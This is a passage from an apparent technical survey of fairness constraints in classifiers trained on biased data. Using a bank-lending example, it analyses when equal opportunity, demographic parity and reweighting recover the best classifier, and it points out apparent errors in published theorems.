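Now suppose all the labels are correct but half of group B's repayers are missing from the data. This is Blum and Stangl's counterexample ($p = 1/2$, $\eta = 0$, $\beta_{POS} = 1/2$). The records for group B contain 250 repayers and 500 defaulters. The classifier $h^*$ approves 250 of these 750 people, or one third, compared with half of group A, so demographic parity rules it out.

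The bank can equalise the shares by refusing 500 repayers in group A or by approving 125 defaulters in group B. If it minimises recorded errors, it approves the defaulters. On the true population, where group B has all its 500 repayers, the resulting classifier approves 625 of group B's 1,000 people, or 62.5%, against 50% in group A, so it violates demographic parity. It also makes 125 errors. Ordinary training would have produced a classifier that makes none, since missing records do no harm without noise.

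For general parameters, the share of group B's records that $h^*$ approves is

$$\frac{p\,[(1-\eta)\beta_{POS}+\eta\beta_{NEG}]}{p\,[(1-\eta)\beta_{POS}+\eta\beta_{NEG}]+(1-p)\,[\eta\beta_{POS}+(1-\eta)\beta_{NEG}]}$$

For $p$ strictly between 0 and 1, this equals $p$, the share in group A, only if $\beta_{POS} = \beta_{NEG}$. The labelling error $\nu$ does not appear, because changing someone's label doesn't change whether $h^*$ approves them.

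Favier, Calders and colleagues (2024), in *How to be fair?*, reach a similar conclusion without assuming uniform noise. They start from a "fair world" in which both groups have the same base rate. Wrong labels leave the distribution of features in each group unchanged, so a model's disparity in approvals is the same on biased and unbiased data. If examples are missing from only one group, at a rate that depends on their label, a model that is fair in the fair world generally shows a disparity on the biased data, and more data does not remove it. Training a model to show no disparity on the biased data then overcorrects, as the bank did when it approved 62.5% of group B.

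Favier and colleagues use this to explain a result from Wick and colleagues' simulations. Penalising disparity on the biased data worked against wrong labels but not against missing examples. A version of the method that measured disparity on unbiased, unlabelled data worked against both.

That version suggests a possible remedy for the bank. Checking demographic parity doesn't require knowing who repaid, so the bank could measure approval shares on its full list of applicants, including people whose outcomes it never recorded. In the 4,000-applicant example with noise ($\eta = 0.2$, $\beta_{POS} = 0.2$), $h^*$ approves half of each group on that list and so satisfies the constraint. Refusing all of group B would again force the bank to refuse all of group A, which would produce 1,600 recorded errors, compared with 720 for $h^*$. Demographic parity therefore recovers $h^*$, but only if the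 list is complete, which it won't be if the missing people never applied.

### Two conflicting claims about demographic parity

Sharma and Deshpande appear to contradict the counterexample. Their Theorem 7 states that, in Blum and Stangl's model, demographic parity recovers $h^*$ if and only if

$$\beta_{POS}(1-\eta)\big(1-2\eta-2r(\nu-\eta)\big)+\eta\beta_{NEG}\big(1-2\eta-2r(1-\eta)\big)>0$$

$$\beta_{POS}\,\eta\big(1-2r(1-\nu)-2\eta(1-r)\big)+(1-\eta)\beta_{NEG}\big(1-2\eta(1-r)\big)>0$$

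In the counterexample, $\eta$ and $\nu$ are zero, $\beta_{POS}$ is one half and $\beta_{NEG}$ is 1. The left sides equal $\tfrac12$ and 1, whatever the size of group B. The theorem therefore predicts recovery in a case where $h^*$ doesn't satisfy the constraint.

The head count above supports Blum and Stangl. The problem seems to lie in a step of the proof that assumes the bias doesn't change a classifier's approval share in group B. The formula for the best classifier under demographic parity relies on the same assumption, since it averages over the original distribution of features. The assumption holds when labels change but nobody is removed from the data. It fails when people go missing at rates that depend on their labels, as they can in the bias model to which Sharma and Deshpande apply the theorem. Their result for equal opportunity doesn't have this problem, because the true positive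 rate stays the same.

With nobody missing ($\beta_{POS} = \beta_{NEG} = 1$), Theorem 7 passes the check. Its second inequality always holds, and the first simplifies to

$$1-2\eta-2r\nu(1-\eta)>0$$

Blum and Stangl's first inequality for equal opportunity simplifies to the same expression, and their second also always holds. So when wrong labels are the only bias, the two constraints recover $h^*$ in the same cases.

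In the wrong-label example, $\eta = 0$, $\nu = 0.6$ and $r = 1/4$, so the left side is 0.7. On the records, $h^*$ approves half of each group, which satisfies demographic parity. It makes 300 recorded errors, compared with 1,700 for refusing everyone and 2,300 for approving everyone. Ordinary training would refuse all of group B, because the people $h^*$ approves there are recorded as 200 repayers and 300 defaulters. Under demographic parity, refusing 100 of those people removes a net 20 recorded errors, but the bank must then also refuse 300 people in group A, which adds 300, so constrained training returns $h^*$.

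This contradicts Blum and Stangl's remark that demographic parity has similar limitations under labelling bias. It also contradicts their reason for leaving demographic parity out of their summary table, which is that it cannot recover $h^*$ even when $\eta = 0$. Liao and Naghizadeh's intuition supports the calculation: changing labels doesn't alter how many people from the group have each score, so any pair of thresholds that equalised approval shares before the change still does so afterwards.

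$h^*$ also passes the test in one other case, when group B loses positives and negatives at the same rate. Theorem 7 is then safe but stricter than necessary, because it keeps group B's weight at $r$ even though the missing records reduce that weight and make it easier for group A's sound data to outweigh group B's.

### Reweighting

If the bank knows that only a fraction $\beta$ of group B's repayers are on record, it can weight each recorded repayer by $1/\beta$ in training. In the example with $\beta = 0.2$, each counts five times. Among the people in group B whom $h^*$ approves, the 80 recorded repayers then count as 400, against 100 defaulters. Among those it refuses, the 20 recorded repayers count as 100, against 400 defaulters. These are the true counts, so ordinary training on the weighted records finds $h^*$.

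This works for any size of group B and any noise rate below one half. In the earlier case where equal opportunity made things worse, the groups were the same size, $\eta$ was 0.4 and nine in ten of group B's repayers were missing. Giving the remaining repayers a weight of 10 raises their weighted count from 60 to 600, against 400 defaulters, so the bank recovers $h^*$ without needing group A to be the majority.

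The bank can also use group A to estimate the weight. If both groups have the same base rate, their ratios of repayers to defaulters should match. Group A's records contain one repayer for every defaulter and group B's contain one for every five, so the bank can infer that one in five of group B's repayers remains in the data.

For wrong labels, Blum and Stangl apply the same rule and multiply group B's recorded positives until their ratio to its recorded negatives matches group A's. Writing $q$ for group A's base rate, the weight is

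$$Z = \frac{1-q(1-\nu)}{(1-\nu)(1-q)}$$

This is larger than $1/(1-\nu)$, because each mislabelled repayer also adds one to the recorded defaulters. If $\eta = 0.2$, $q = 0.5$ and $\nu = 0.9$, for example, the people in group B whom $h^*$ approves are recorded as 40 repayers and 460 defaulters, and those it refuses as 10 repayers and 490 defaulters. $Z$ is then 19, and multiplying the repayers by it gives 760 against 460 and 190 against 490, so the bank approves the first set and refuses the second, as $h^*$ does. A weight of $1/(1-\nu) = 10$ would give only 400 against 460 in the first set, and the bank would still refuse the whole group. Any weight between 11.5 and 49 works in this example, and Blum and Stangl prove that $Z$ always falls inside the corresponding range.

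But the true ratio is 400 to 100, not 760 to 460. Reweighting recovers only which outcome is more common for each kind of applicant. That is enough here because the model has just two kinds, those who repay with probability $1-\eta$ and those who repay with probability $\eta$. Real applicants vary more. Suppose the base rate is 30%, $\nu$ is again 0.9, and an applicant in group B has a 60% chance of repaying. Only 6% of such applicants are recorded as repayers. Each recorded repayer gets a weight of about 13.9, which gives roughly 0.88 weighted repayers for each recorded defaulter, so the bank wrongly refuses these applicants. By the same arithmetic, it approves people in group B only if their chance of repaying is above about 67%.

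Kamiran and Calders' older "reweighing" algorithm weights examples so that group and label are statistically independent in the weighted data. Favier and colleagues show that its correction is the inverse of what missing examples do to the odds of a positive label. Anyone using the algorithm is therefore implicitly assuming that examples are missing, which is how Favier and colleagues explain why it did not fix wrong labels in Wick and colleagues' simulations. Blum and Stangl's success with wrong labels is consistent with this but depends on their simple noise model.

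### When two biases cancel out

The bank sets its weights from a single ratio, so reweighting fails if two biases together leave that ratio unchanged. In Blum and Stangl's example, $h^*$ is a perfect predictor and a quarter of each group repays ($p = 1/4$, $\eta = 0$). If group B has 1,200 people, 300 repay and 900 default. Two thirds of the defaulters are missing from the data ($\beta_{NEG} = 1/3$). All the repayers remain ($\beta_{POS} = 1$), but half of them are mislabelled ($\nu = 1/2$).

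The records now show 150 repayers and 450 defaulters, so one quarter are still positive, as in group A. The weight is therefore 1, and reweighting changes nothing. But the 300 people whom $h^*$ approves are recorded as 150 repayers and 150 defaulters, so approving them all and refusing them all give the same error in ordinary training.

Slightly stronger bias turns this tie into a clear failure. With $\nu = 0.6$ and $\beta_{NEG} = 0.2$, the records show 120 repayers and 360 defaulters, again one quarter positive, but the people $h^*$ approves are recorded as 120 repayers and 180 defaulters. After reweighting, the bank refuses everyone in group B, including all 300 people who would repay.

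Equal opportunity works in this case if group A is large enough. With 3,600 people in group A, 900 of whom repay, $h^*$ makes 180 recorded errors across both groups. Refusing everyone makes 1,020 and approving everyone makes 3,060, so constrained training returns $h^*$.

### What the bank needs to know

Reweighting would have worked in the last example with any weight above 1.5. The bank cannot learn this from the ratio, because unbiased records would show the same ratio. It would need separate evidence about the labels, such as an audit of a sample of group B's recorded defaulters. Blum and Stangl warn that the form of the correction depends on the exact bias model. *ProbLog4Fairness* (2025) accepts this dependence and models the biasing process explicitly, aiming for the classifier that would make the fewest errors on unbiased data.

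Equal opportunity doesn't require such evidence about the bias, as long as every recorded positive is real and the inequalities hold. It is the better choice if group B is small and the bank doesn't know how its records went wrong. Reweighting is safer if the groups are about the same size and the bank is confident that missing records are the only problem.

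## How far does the recovery result extend beyond its original model?

Blum and Stangl's model contains only two kinds of applicant, whereas a real bank's applicants can have any probability of repaying. The bank also usually picks its classifier from a limited class, such as simple scorecards. Sharma and Deshpande tried to prove recovery under weaker assumptions. The original swap-by-swap proof does not work for arbitrary populations, so they replaced it with an argument about cut-offs.

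### What bias does to an applicant's score

Let $s$ be the probability that an applicant from group B with features $x$ repays, and call it the applicant's score. Take a large number of applicants with the same features. A share $s$ of them repay and a share $1-s$ default. The records keep $\beta_{POS}\,s$ as repayers and $\beta_{NEG}(1-s)$ as defaulters, and a fraction $1-\nu$ of the remaining repayers have the right label. The score that the bank would calculate from its records is therefore

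$$\tilde{s} = \frac{(1-\nu)\beta_{POS}\,s}{\beta_{POS}\,s+\beta_{NEG}(1-s)}$$

In the example of 4,000 applicants, with four in five of group B's repayers missing, a true score of 0.8 becomes 80/180, or 0.44, and a true score of 0.2 becomes 20/420, or about 0.05.

This is a linear fractional transformation, a ratio of two linear expressions:

$$\tilde{s} = \frac{Ps+Q}{Rs+S}$$

Here $P=(1-\nu)\beta_{POS}$, $Q=0$, $R=\beta_{POS}-\beta_{NEG}$ and $S=\beta_{NEG}$. Sharma and Deshpande show that such a transformation keeps people in the same order if $PS-QR$, $S$ and $R+S$ are all at least zero. $PS-QR$ is $(1-\nu)\beta_{POS}\beta_{NEG}$, which is positive. So even very biased records preserve the correct order of group B's applicants, but they misplace the point in that order at which repayment becomes more likely than default.

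Other kinds of bias have the same form. If the records also list a fraction $\nu'$ of group B's defaulters as repayers, and nobody is missing, then $\tilde{s}=(1-\nu-\nu')s+\nu'$, which again preserves the order as long as $\nu+\nu'$ is below one. But a correct ranking is not enough for recovery. Suppose the only bias is that the records list one in ten of group B's defaulters as repayers. Group B then has 550 recorded repayers. $h^*$ approves 410 of them, or 75%, compared with 80% in group A, so equal opportunity would rule it out.

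### Cut-offs and the empty gap

Ordinary training approves people whose recorded score is at least one half. In the example, that corresponds to a true score of 0.83, which nobody in group B reaches.

The best classifier under a fairness constraint also applies a cut-off to the score, but the cut-off may differ between groups. *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off* (2026) restates this result for several fairness constraints, assuming that scores do not concentrate on single values. In Blum and Stangl's model they do concentrate, on $\eta$ and $1-\eta$. When this happens, a bank might have to treat people with the same score differently to satisfy the constraint exactly. That isn't a problem here, because $h^*$ satisfies the constraint while treating equal scores alike.

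As in the earlier argument about a price on unfairness, suppose the bank gives itself a credit for group B's true positive rate and an equal charge for group A's. Write $\lambda$ for the size of that weight divided by the number of applicants, and $q$ for the base rate. Sharma and Deshpande derive the resulting cut-offs on the true score:

$$t_A = \frac{1}{2-\dfrac{\lambda}{(1-r)q}} \qquad\qquad t_B = \frac{1}{1+\dfrac{(1-2\nu)\beta_{POS}}{\beta_{NEG}}+\dfrac{\lambda}{\beta_{NEG}\,r\,q}}$$

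A larger weight lowers group B's cut-off and raises group A's. For the 4,000 applicants, the formulas give these values.

| Weight, in errors | Group A's cut-off | Group B's cut-off | Resulting decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.83 | Refuses all of group B |
| 100 | 0.52 | 0.71 | Same as $h^*$ |
| 1,000 | 0.75 | 0.31 | Same as $h^*$ |
| 1,500 | 1.00 | 0.24 | Refuses all of group A |

The cut-offs 0.52 and 0.75 lead to identical decisions because nobody scores between 0.2 and 0.8. Recovery therefore requires only that both cut-offs fall in the empty gap between $\eta$ and $1-\eta$, not that the bank find the right cut-off of one half.

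A weight works for both groups when it puts both cut-offs in the gap. In the earlier case where no weight worked for both, the gap ran only from 0.4 to 0.6. By this argument, Blum and Stangl's two inequalities are necessary as well as sufficient when everyone has the same noise rate (Theorem 6 in the preprint, 4.2 in the conference version).

### Noise that varies from person to person

The cut-off argument only requires that nobody score strictly between $\eta$ and $1-\eta$. Theorem 5 (4.1 in the conference version) therefore allows each person their own noise rate, as long as none exceeds a bound $\eta$ below one half. Statisticians call this Massart noise. The two inequalities stay the same, except that $\eta$ is now the bound rather than the common noise rate.

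The theorem needs one more assumption than its statement suggests, which is that the people whom $h^*$ approves have the same average noise rate in both groups. Sharma and Deshpande assume that $h^*$ approves the same share of each group and that the groups have the same base rate, and they conclude that $h^*$ satisfies equal opportunity, but this doesn't follow. Suppose $h^*$ approves half of each group, and the noise rate is 20% for everyone in group A and 10% for everyone in group B. Both base rates are 50%, but the true positive rate of $h^*$ is 80% in group A and 90% in group B, so the equal opportunity constraint rules out $h^*$.

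The bound has to cover the applicants with the highest noise rates, even if they are rare. Suppose the bank again has 3,000 applicants in group A and 1,000 in group B, and only 1% of group B's repayers are on record. In both groups, the noise rate is 5% for nine in ten applicants and 45% for the rest. The average is 9%, but the inequalities must use 45%, so the first one fails.

Failure to recover $h^*$ adds far fewer errors here than it did with uniform noise. Constrained training still approves everyone with a 95% chance of repaying, and differs from $h^*$ only in refusing the 200 applicants with a 55% chance. Those refusals add 20 errors on the true population, for a total of 380 compared with 360 for $h^*$. Ordinary training refuses all of group B and makes 770 errors.

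### When scores fill the gap

Most populations have no gap. If some applicants have a 49% chance of repaying and others have a 51% chance, almost any shift in a cut-off changes the decision for someone, so exact recovery is usually impossible.

The constraint can still help a great deal. Suppose scores in both groups are spread evenly between 0 and 1, group B makes up a quarter of the 4,000 applicants, and four in five of its repayers are missing from the data. Because the groups have the same score distribution, equal opportunity requires the same cut-off for both. The common cut-off with the fewest recorded errors is 0.56.

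| | Group A's cut-off | Group B's cut-off | Errors on the true population |
|---|---|---|---|
| $h^*$ | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1,000 |
| Ordinary training | 0.50 | 0.83 | 1,111 |
| Training under equal opportunity | 0.56 | 0.56 | 1,012 |

The constraint removes nearly nine tenths of the damage, at the price of slightly worse decisions in group A.

For populations like this, Sharma and Deshpande compare the constrained classifier with one that may abstain. Suppose an abstention counts as $\kappa$ of an error, where $\kappa$ is below one half. The best abstaining classifier rejects people who score at most $\kappa$, approves those who score at least $1-\kappa$ and passes the rest to somebody else, because deciding about them would produce more than $\kappa$ errors per person on average. This creates an artificial gap between the scores of the people it rejects and those it approves. By Theorem 9 (5.2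 in the conference version), the constrained classifier, trained on biased data, agrees with the abstaining one on everyone the latter decides about. The theorem requires the usual two inequalities to hold with $\kappa$ in place of $\eta$, and the abstaining classifier to satisfy equal opportunity among the people it decides about.

The constrained classifier labels everyone, including the people in the middle, for whom the theorem gives no guarantee. A smaller $\kappa$ makes the inequalities easier to satisfy but leaves more people without a guarantee.

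However, the proof assumes at one step that nobody scores between $\kappa$ and $1-\kappa$. That assumption holds in the noise models above but not for arbitrary data, and without it the theorem can fail. One example has two groups of 1,800 people.

| Chance of repaying | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 900 | 450 |
| 70% | 0 | 450 |
| 30% | 0 | 450 |
| 10% | 900 | 450 |

Suppose $\kappa$ is 0.2 and the records are sound, so that both inequalities hold. The abstaining classifier decides only about people in the top and bottom rows, and its true positive rate among them is 90% in each group. Without a fairness constraint, a classifier that has to decide about everyone would approve the top two rows, which gives a true positive rate of 90% in group A but only 80% in group B.

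To raise group B's rate to 90%, the bank would have to approve 300 people with a 30% chance of repaying, which brings the total to 660 errors. If it instead lowered group A's rate by refusing 100 of that group's 900 safest applicants, the total would be only 620. Constrained training therefore refuses 100 people whom the abstaining classifier would approve.

The conclusion holds if some weight puts both cut-offs between $\kappa$ and $1-\kappa$ and makes the true positive rates equal. The evenly spread population meets this condition for any $\kappa$ below 0.44. At that value, only about one applicant in nine falls between $\kappa$ and $1-\kappa$, so the guarantee covers most people.

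### Limited classes of classifier

A scorecard with a few questions may not be able to apply a cut-off to the true score. The best scorecard in the bank's class may approve some people who probably won't repay, because no scorecard in the class separates them from better applicants. Theorem 10 (6.2 in the conference version) covers arbitrary classes, where $h^*$ is now the most accurate classifier in the class. It assumes equal base rates and requires $h^*$ to be fair and stable.

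$h^*$ is stable if it stays the best in its class when the scores in each group change slightly. Sharma and Deshpande allow any order-preserving transformation $(Ps+Q)/(Rs+1)$ in which $P$ is within $\epsilon$ of 1 and both $Q$ and $R$ are within $\epsilon$ of 0. If the class contains only a handful of scorecards and one is clearly better than the others, small changes won't change which one is best. If the class contains every possible classifier, stability again requires a gap around one half, since scaling the scores by 1.05 moves the cut-off to 0.476.

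The theorem then guarantees recovery if three conditions hold:

$$(1-\epsilon)\beta_{NEG} \leq \beta_{POS} \leq (1+\epsilon)\beta_{NEG}$$

$$r\big((1-\nu)\beta_{POS}-(1-\epsilon)\beta_{NEG}\big)+\epsilon(1-r) \geq 0$$

$$r\big((1+\epsilon)\beta_{NEG}-(1-\nu)\beta_{POS}\big)+\epsilon(1-r) \geq 0$$

The first condition is very restrictive. Sharma and Deshpande illustrate the theorem with $r=0.2$, $\nu=0.1$ and $\epsilon=0.05$, and say it covers extreme under-representation. It covers the loss of 99% of group B's records, but only if positives and negatives go missing at nearly the same rate. If all the negatives remain, no more than 5% of the positives may be missing. The example of 4,000 applicants, where $\beta_{POS}$ is a fifth of $\beta_{NEG}$, would need an $\epsilon$ of 0.8, and $h^*$ is not nearly that stable.

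This restriction seems to come from the proof and not from the problem. The proof applies the recorded scores to group B's original mix of applicants, but missing records change the mix too. (The same oversight affects their theorem on demographic parity.) Counting the actual records, the net gain from approving applicants with score $s$ is proportional to

$$\Big(\beta_{NEG}+(1-2\nu)\beta_{POS}+\frac{\lambda}{rq}\Big)s-\beta_{NEG}$$

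The denominator of $\tilde{s}$ has cancelled, so the bias acts on group B as if it multiplied every true score by a constant. $h^*$ only needs to be stable under that kind of scaling, and the three conditions reduce to two:

$$r\big((1-2\nu)\beta_{POS}-(1-2\epsilon)\beta_{NEG}\big)+2\epsilon(1-r) \geq 0$$

$$r\big((1+2\epsilon)\beta_{NEG}-(1-2\nu)\beta_{POS}\big)+2\epsilon(1-r) \geq 0$$

With Sharma and Deshpande's numbers, group B could now lose 37% of its positives while keeping all its negatives. In Blum and Stangl's model, $h^*$ survives a downward scaling of up to $\epsilon=(1-2\eta)/(2(1-\eta))$. As a check on the algebra, substituting this value turns the first condition into their first inequality, except when there is a tie.

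Both versions of the argument optimise decisions for each group separately, so the class must let the bank combine any rule for group A with any rule for group B. This rules out a single scorecard for everyone.

### Bias that acts repeatedly

Records often pass through several stages, each of which may lose or mislabel some. Sharma and Deshpande model this by applying the same kind of bias $t$ times, each time to the data left by the previous round. Composing two linear fractional transformations gives another, so the scores keep their order throughout.

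They derive a limit on the number of rounds (Corollary 14, or 7.4 in the conference version):

$$t < \frac{\log K}{\log(1/\beta_{NEG})}, \qquad K = \frac{(1-2\eta)(1-r)}{(1-\eta)r}-\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}+2$$

Here $\beta_{NEG}$ is the smallest share of negatives that any round keeps. If group B is a quarter of the population, the noise rate is 0.2, and each round keeps at least 90% of the negatives, then $K=4$ and the limit is 13 rounds. This is the most favourable case, and if each round may also lose 10% of the positives, the conditions of the underlying Theorem 13 fail after 9 rounds.

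Sharma and Deshpande present these conditions as necessary for recovery, but their proof can show only when recovery is guaranteed, not when it is impossible. It sets each bias term to its worst value and checks whether a suitable weight still exists. The corollary therefore shows only when this guarantee stops holding.

In the example, recovery holds after any number of rounds. Each true positive ends up correctly recorded, mislabelled or missing, with probabilities that don't depend on its features. Each true negative ends up correctly recorded or missing. This is the original one-round model with different parameters, so the ranges from the earlier section still apply. If group B makes up a quarter of the population, recovery holds for any noise rate below one third.

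Theorem 12, on the limit of infinitely many rounds, has a related problem. Its first part states that recovery eventually becomes impossible if $\beta_{NEG}$ is below one. The proof keeps the weight $\lambda$ fixed across rounds, although the bank would choose a new weight for each data set.

The second part covers the case where no negatives are ever lost. Mislabelled positives then count as negatives and stay in the records for good. The share of group B's positives that eventually end up there is

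$$F = \frac{\nu\beta_{POS}}{1-\beta_{POS}(1-\nu)}$$

The published condition on $F$ contains a sign error in its last simplification. The line before it gives

$$F < \frac{1-2\eta}{(1-\eta)r}-1$$

For two groups of equal size and a noise rate of 0.2, recovery requires $F$ to be below one half. If each round loses 10% of the positives and mislabels 10% of the rest, $F$ is 0.47 and recovery still works. If each round instead mislabels 20% of the rest, $F$ is 0.64 and constrained training eventually produces a classifier that rejects everyone. Even when $F$ is 0.47, correctly recorded positives become so rare that a real bank would soon be unable to measure group B's true positive rate.

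In all these results, the bias does not depend on the classifier, but in lending, current decisions affect which records are collected later. Sharma and Deshpande identify this feedback as an open question. *Adaptive Bounded Exploration and Intermediate Actions for Data Debiasing* (2025) studies a related process, in which a decision maker corrects biased estimates by admitting some people below the usual cut-off and observing their outcomes. If a fairness constraint lowers a group's cut-off, the decision maker explores a narrower range of scores, and the estimates for that group improve more slowly. A constraint could therefore improve current decisions while delaying the correction of the data.

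### Learning the cut-offs from a limited sample

Sharma and Deshpande still assume unlimited data. Later work gives some idea of how much data fair cut-offs require, though mostly for sound data.

Sharma and colleagues, in their work on estimating the trade-off between fairness and accuracy, bound the average error in an estimated cut-off when the bank has $N$ people's true scores. For equal opportunity, with the weight held fixed, the main term of the bound is proportional to

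$$\frac{1}{\pi^{3/2}\sqrt{N}}$$

when $\pi$, the share of the whole population who are positives from the group in question, is small. Halving that share multiplies the sample size needed for the same bound by about eight. This is an upper bound, so a bank might manage with less. But it suggests that missing positives could be expensive in practice. And a bank with biased records doesn't have true scores to begin with.

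*Finite-Sample and Distribution-Free Fair Classification* (2024) gives upper and lower bounds on the accuracy lost when a classifier must satisfy equal opportunity and learn from a finite sample. It also compares classifiers that may use a person's group with those that may not, which matters here because every recovery theorem above assumes that the classifier may use the group. *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (2026) provides finite-sample guarantees for problems with more than two labels. Neither result establishes how many biased records a bank needs to recover $h^*$.

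### The assumption that remains

All of these extensions still require $h^*$, or the abstaining classifier that replaces it, to satisfy equal opportunity on the true distribution. In *On Optimal Steering to Achieve Exact Fairness*, Sharma, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2025) examine how strict this requirement is. They call a distribution ideal if the best classifier on it is exactly fair however wrongful approvals are weighted against wrongful refusals, and note that Blum and Stangl's true distribution is ideal by construction.

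Sharma, Bhattacharyya and colleagues consider a single feature that follows a normal distribution among the repayers and among the defaulters of each group. They prove that a population is ideal for equal opportunity only if the groups have the same base rate, the same ratio of the repayers' spread to the defaulters' spread, and the same distance between the average repayer and the average defaulter, measured in standard deviations of the repayers. Real groups would meet all three conditions only by coincidence. The researchers therefore look for the nearest ideal distribution and alter the data to match it, instead of trying to recover the best classifier for the given population.

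## What must be true of the groups for the argument to hold?

Equal opportunity can recover $h^*$ only if $h^*$ satisfies it on the true population. Blum and Stangl ensure this by giving both groups the same $p$ and $\eta$, and therefore the same base rate. They explain that equal base rates let them avoid known impossibility results about combining accuracy with fairness, but concede that the assumption may be unrealistic in some settings.

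### When the groups really differ

Unless $h^*$ is a perfect predictor, its true positive rate is lower in a group where it approves a smaller share of people, because more of the people in that group who would repay are among those it refuses. Suppose $\eta$ is 0.2 and $h^*$ approves half of group A but a fifth of group B. Its true positive rate in group A is 80%. Of 1,000 people in group B, $h^*$ approves 200, of whom 160 repay, and refuses 800, of whom another 160 would have repaid. Its true positive rate in group B is therefore 50%, so equal opportunity rules out $h^*$.

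If $h^*$ approves shares $p_A$ and $p_B$ of the groups and has noise rates $\eta_A$ and $\eta_B$, its true positive rates are equal exactly when

$$\frac{p_A}{1-p_A}\cdot\frac{1-\eta_A}{\eta_A}=\frac{p_B}{1-p_B}\cdot\frac{1-\eta_B}{\eta_B}$$

Equal $p$ and equal $\eta$ guarantee equal true positive rates, but other combinations can produce them by coincidence. For example, if $h^*$ approves a fifth of group B, a noise rate of about 6% there would bring the group's true positive rate back to 80%.

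If the records are sound, enforcing equal opportunity on such groups only adds errors. With 3,000 people in group A and 1,000 in group B, equalising the rates with the fewest errors means approving 480 more people in group B, 384 of whom default. This adds a net 288 errors to the 800 that $h^*$ makes.

If the records are biased, the constraint may still be worth having. The next table shows a hypothetical case in which four in five of group B's repayers are missing and $h^*$ approves half of group A. In every row, $h^*$ makes 800 errors.

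| Share of group B that $h^*$ approves | True positive rate of $h^*$ in group B | Errors of ordinary training on the true population | Errors of training under equal opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | 1,100 | 800 |
| 40% | 73% | 1,040 | 882 |
| 30% | 63% | 980 | 989 |
| 20% | 50% | 920 | 1,138 |

Ordinary training refuses all of group B in each row. Constrained training treats group B exactly as $h^*$ would, but it refuses some good applicants in group A to lower that group's true positive rate to group B's. A modest difference between the groups therefore reduces the bank's accuracy somewhat without cancelling the benefit. In this example the benefit disappears when $h^*$ approves about 30% of group B.

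### One set of records, several possible populations

The bank can't learn from its records whether the groups differ. Of group B's 600 records in the earlier example, the constrained classifier approves 180 (80 repayers and 100 defaulters) and refuses 420 (20 repayers and 400 defaulters). Ordinary training produces a classifier that refuses all 600.

These records could come from 1,000 people, half of whom repay, with four in five of the repayers missing. They could also accurately describe 600 people, one in six of whom repays. The table includes two cases in between. The constrained classifier is the same in all four cases because the bank sees the same records.

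| Share of group B's repayers on record | People behind the 600 records | True base rate | Errors if the bank refuses all of them | Errors of the constrained classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1,000 | 50% | 500 | 200 |
| 50% | 700 | 29% | 200 | 140 |
| 80% | 625 | 20% | 125 | 125 |
| 100% | 600 | 17% | 100 | 120 |

The constraint avoids 300 errors per 1,000 people in group B if the first row is true, but adds 20 errors per 600 people if the last row is true. A larger sample from the same source would have the same proportions, so it would not help the bank tell which row is true.

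Wrong labels could have produced these records too. Suppose nobody is missing, 200 of the 600 people repay, and the bank has recorded half of those 200 as defaulters. Refusing everyone then makes 200 errors, and the constrained classifier makes 60.

The second row shows that equal base rates are not necessary. Half of group A repays and only 29% of group B does, yet the constrained classifier is still the best one for group B and has a true positive rate of 80% in both groups. This is possible because the noise in group B is no longer uniform. In that group, 38% of the people approved by the best classifier default, while only 9% of those it refuses would have repaid.

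A bank that cares only about errors doesn't need to be sure which explanation is right. Per 1,000 future applicants from group B, the constraint prevents 300 errors in the first row and adds about 33 in the last. If those were the only two possibilities, the constraint would reduce expected errors whenever the first was more than 10% likely. It adds far fewer errors in the last row than it prevents in the first because it changes decisions only about people whose recorded outcomes are close to evenly split. When $h^*$ approved a fifth of group B in the previous table, constrained training also had to refuse good applicants in group A, and it added many more errors.

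Some outside evidence would narrow the range. A complete list of applicants would show whether 1,000 people or 600 applied. However, it would leave out anyone who never applied and would not reveal wrong labels.

### "We're all equal" and "what you see is what you get"

The first and last rows correspond to assumptions that researchers had named before Blum and Stangl. Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, distinguish the qualities a decision-maker would ideally consider (the "construct space") from the measurements that stand in for them (the "observed space"). For example, a college may care about an applicant's grit but have only a questionnaire score.

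"What you see is what you get" is the assumption that the measurements reflect the qualities accurately, so that people who differ on one differ about as much on the other. "We're all equal" is the assumption that the groups have nearly the same distribution of the qualities. If the measurements show a gap between the groups, the two assumptions contradict each other, as *Towards Equalised Odds as Fairness Metric in Academic Performance Prediction* (2022) points out. Friedler and colleagues note that biased measurement can also widen a real gap, in which case neither assumption holds.

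Friedler and colleagues allow a second reading of "we're all equal", in which the groups differ but a decision maker should treat them as if they did not, because the differences come from circumstances outside people's control, such as the quality of the local school. They treat the two readings as mathematically the same, but only the factual reading supports the claim that the constraint improves accuracy. A bank that adopts the second reading may have a good moral reason to approve more people in group B, but it should expect more defaults.

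According to Friedler and colleagues, no method avoids discrimination both when the groups really differ and when biased measurement has exaggerated the gap between them. In the first case, a method that gives the groups equal outcomes discriminates against members of the more able group. In the second, a method that uses the measurements uncorrected discriminates against the group whose ability they understate. *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (2019) argues that the real disagreement between people who want to treat similar individuals alike and people who want to treat groups alike is also about which of these cases applies.

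Yeom and Tschantz (2018), in *Discriminative but Not Discriminatory*, work out which constraint suits which assumption. They say that a model amplifies disparity if the gap in its outcomes between groups is larger than the real gap in the quality that matters. Demographic parity always avoids this, since it leaves no gap in outcomes. But if the real gap is $d$, no classifier that satisfies demographic parity can have an accuracy above

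$$1-\frac{d}{2}$$

when both groups count equally. If 50% of group A and 30% of group B would repay, the limit is 90%, even for a bank that could foresee every outcome. Equalised odds permits a perfect predictor whatever the gap, and it prevents amplification if the labels are right. If the labels are biased, it may fail to prevent it. Yeom and Tschantz therefore match demographic parity with "we're all equal" and equalised odds with "what you see is what you get".

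This pairing is compatible with Blum and Stangl's result, which uses equal opportunity, a weaker form of equalised odds, on biased labels, because the two papers allow different kinds of bias. Yeom and Tschantz allow the recorded labels to differ from the truth in any way, and show that some biased labels defeat the test. Blum and Stangl allow only biases that leave the true positive rate unchanged. In effect, they assume "we're all equal" about the true population and "what you see is what you get" about group A. For group B, they assume only that every recorded positive is real and that the recorded positives are typical of all positives.

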